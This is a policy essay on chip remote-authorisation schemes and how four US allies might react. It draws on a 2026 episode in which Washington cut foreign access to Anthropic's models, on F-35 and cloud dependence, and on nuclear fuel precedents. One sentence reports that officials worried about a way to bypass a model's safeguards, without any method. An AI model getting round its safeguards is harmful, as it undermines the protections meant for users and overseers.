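Whether each permission covers one chip or all chips may matter more than the number of keys. A key holder who authorises chips individually can stop those in one data centre or one country. Under Buterin's proposal, a single message authorises every chip in the world, so Washington can't stop Dutch chips without stopping its own. An ally should find that far easier to accept.

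But a universal permission, the version allies would find least threatening, would be nearly useless for export control, though it would be useful for a worldwide pause. It would do nothing about smuggling, because a chip in Shanghai could use the same message as a chip in Seattle. To keep computing power from China, the permissions have to distinguish between chips.

### When Washington cut off an AI model

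In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could withdraw technology that allies were using. It ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

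So Washington did cut its allies off from a frontier AI model, although Americans lost access too. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also describes the directive as an attempt to prevent use by foreign nationals. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but thought the problem was too minor to justify the directive.

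The cut-off lasted less than three weeks. In late June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Washington then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

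In South Korea, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung lost access to Mythos less than a month after receiving it for security work (Nam, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, 2026). The science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing a response. In Japan, finance minister Satsuki Katayama asked the United States for an explanation (ABC Color, *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA*, 2026). During the cut-off, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a model that it presented as an alternative (Constantin, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, 2026).

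The European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen repeated that Europe was not a security risk, an objection she had made to the AI Diffusion Framework, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). This time she added that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

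The worry continued after the order ended. At the end of August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, said that export controls on the best AI models could return at any time and that Korea had to keep its own ability to make such models (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

This is the best available evidence of how allies might see remote authorisation, and it suggests they would resist. Washington gave its allies no exemption and little explanation. Disabling chips could also do more damage than the June cutoff, when customers could switch to another company's model and Anthropic's older ones still worked. If a chip stops, so does every model running on it, including the home-grown models that Ha wants as insurance. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors. If those needed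 US authorisation to run, a national model would lose much of its purpose.

The episode is weaker evidence of how the allies would respond to shared keys, because they were objecting to a decision that Washington made alone. Nobody had asked them whether they would accept a decision on which they had a vote.

### Allies complain about dependence and keep buying

The Dutch have had a similar argument about American cloud services. In March 2025 Dutch legislators voted for motions calling on the government to rely less on American cloud companies. In May the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended its services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a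 German alternative.

Yet the Dutch tax authority decided in the same year to move its office work to Microsoft's cloud, saying no European product was good enough. The Dutch would find it even harder to stop depending on American AI chips, however much they disliked it, because Europe makes no competitor to Nvidia's best processors.

Military aircraft are a tougher test, because a country might need them during a dispute with the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all fly the American F-35 fighter. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European politicians and newspapers asked whether the aircraft contained a "kill switch". The Pentagon's F-35 office said it did not, and there is no public evidence of one. The United States hardly needs one, though, because the aircraft depend on American spare parts and software updates.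 In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that in an emergency one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone.

In August 2025 Spain ruled out buying the F-35, but Denmark ordered 16 more that October. It did so even though President Trump had spent much of the year demanding Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. Governments will evidently accept a lot of American control over equipment they badly want.

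This supports the idea that allies would tolerate a lock if the alternative were worse chips. But they bought the F-35 believing that nobody could switch it off, and their governments repeated that assurance when voters became nervous. No minister could deny that a chip with a weekly licence can be switched off. Such a chip would also leave only a few days to negotiate, whereas an F-35 that stops getting parts can fly for a while.

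No published poll appears to have asked people or officials in the four countries about chips that need remote authorisation. General surveys of trust in the United States would not help much, because acceptance depends heavily on who besides the United States holds an authorisation key.

### Reasons to say yes

The four governments currently have no say in how American companies use the AI chips that their own industries help to make. Holding a share of the authorisation keys would give them a say. If a universal permission needed three signatures out of five, the four could together stop American data centres as well as their own. A small country that thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic might reasonably want that power more than it fears having its own chips locked.

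There are signs that they take the danger seriously. A draft revision of Japan's national AI plan, written with models such as Mythos in mind, highlights the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It promises closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. This is a long way from supporting a pause, and the government could cooperate against cyberattacks without placing any controls on chips.

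South Korea might bargain over the lock. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, said during the June cut-off that the country should use its strength in chipmaking to become a trusted partner and so keep its access to the best AI. Lim was not talking about remote authorisation or speaking for the government, but his reasoning would favour a deal in which South Korea withheld memory from processors without the lock in return for guaranteed access to models.

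Supporters often compare chip controls to nuclear safeguards. Fist, one of the three who proposed expiring licences, has pointed to the network of seismometers that makes a ban on nuclear tests enforceable. Seismometers can detect a test but can't prevent one, so the comparison fits location checks better than locks.

Nuclear fuel is a better precedent. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have accepted American restrictions on how they use it within their own borders. South Korea needs US consent to reprocess fuel covered by its agreement with the US, and Taiwan has promised not to enrich or reprocess at all. They accepted these restrictions to get reactors and fuel, and partly because they recognised the danger of proliferation. But South Korea has spent years trying to loosen the terms, and even the strictest agreement doesn't let US officials shut down a working reactor.

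### How each government might answer

Everything in this table is inference. It assumes that a US-held key would come with permissions for individual chips, since Washington would want to stop smuggling, and that shared keys or an international body would use a universal permission. Under shared keys, the United States and the four governments would each hold one key, and three signatures would be enough to grant permission. The international body would include China.

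| Government | US alone holds the key | Shared keys | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Would oppose it publicly; might tolerate it as a condition of buying chips | Plausible, if the EU approved | Plausible, if the EU had a strong voice |
| Japan | Reluctant, and would seek an exemption in private | Fairly likely, if it held its own key | Doubtful, if China could stop the chips alone |
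| South Korea | Companies would comply; the government would avoid passing a law | Plausible, in return for guaranteed access | Would wait for larger countries |
| Taiwan | The most likely of the four to accept | Likely, if it took part as an equal | Very unlikely |

The Dutch objection to the MATCH Act would apply even more strongly to a US-held key, which could stop data centres in the Netherlands. Sharing the keys would only partly answer the complaint about sovereignty. If the rule were three signatures out of five, three other governments could still cut off the Netherlands' computing power, and other EU countries would ask why the Netherlands was the only EU country with a vote.

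Japan would probably respond more quietly. It prefers rules that apply to every country, and a universal permission fits that preference. It would also have the staff to run a key, which is not certain for every government here. Japan would find it much harder to accept a body in which China could withhold a necessary signature, because Beijing imposed export bans on Japanese organisations in 2026.

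South Korea's government might again say little and leave Samsung and SK Hynix to follow Washington's rules. But that approach worked because the burden fell on two exporters. A remote authorisation requirement would also affect Korean banks, hospitals and the national AI project, so ministers could no longer treat it as a matter between Washington and the companies.

Taiwan is the exception to the general dislike of a US-held key. It would already need American help to survive a war, so it loses less by also relying on the US to authorise its chips. It might even welcome a way to disable chips captured by an invading army. But a future US administration could use the key as leverage in trade talks, as the US has used tariffs. TSMC would also worry about losing customers who preferred unlocked chips from Chinese factories.

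Authorisation by an international body would be the worst arrangement for Taiwan. China keeps Taiwan out of the United Nations and most organisations linked to it, so China would probably have a vote on authorising the chips in Taiwan's data centres and Taiwan would not.

The shared arrangement seems the most promising for the other three, but Washington would have to give allied governments a collective power to stop American data centres at a time when US officials believe they are in a race with China. The arrangement also would not solve smuggling unless the United States kept a separate system for licensing individual chips. If it did, the allies would have good reason to question whether the shared keys protected them at all.
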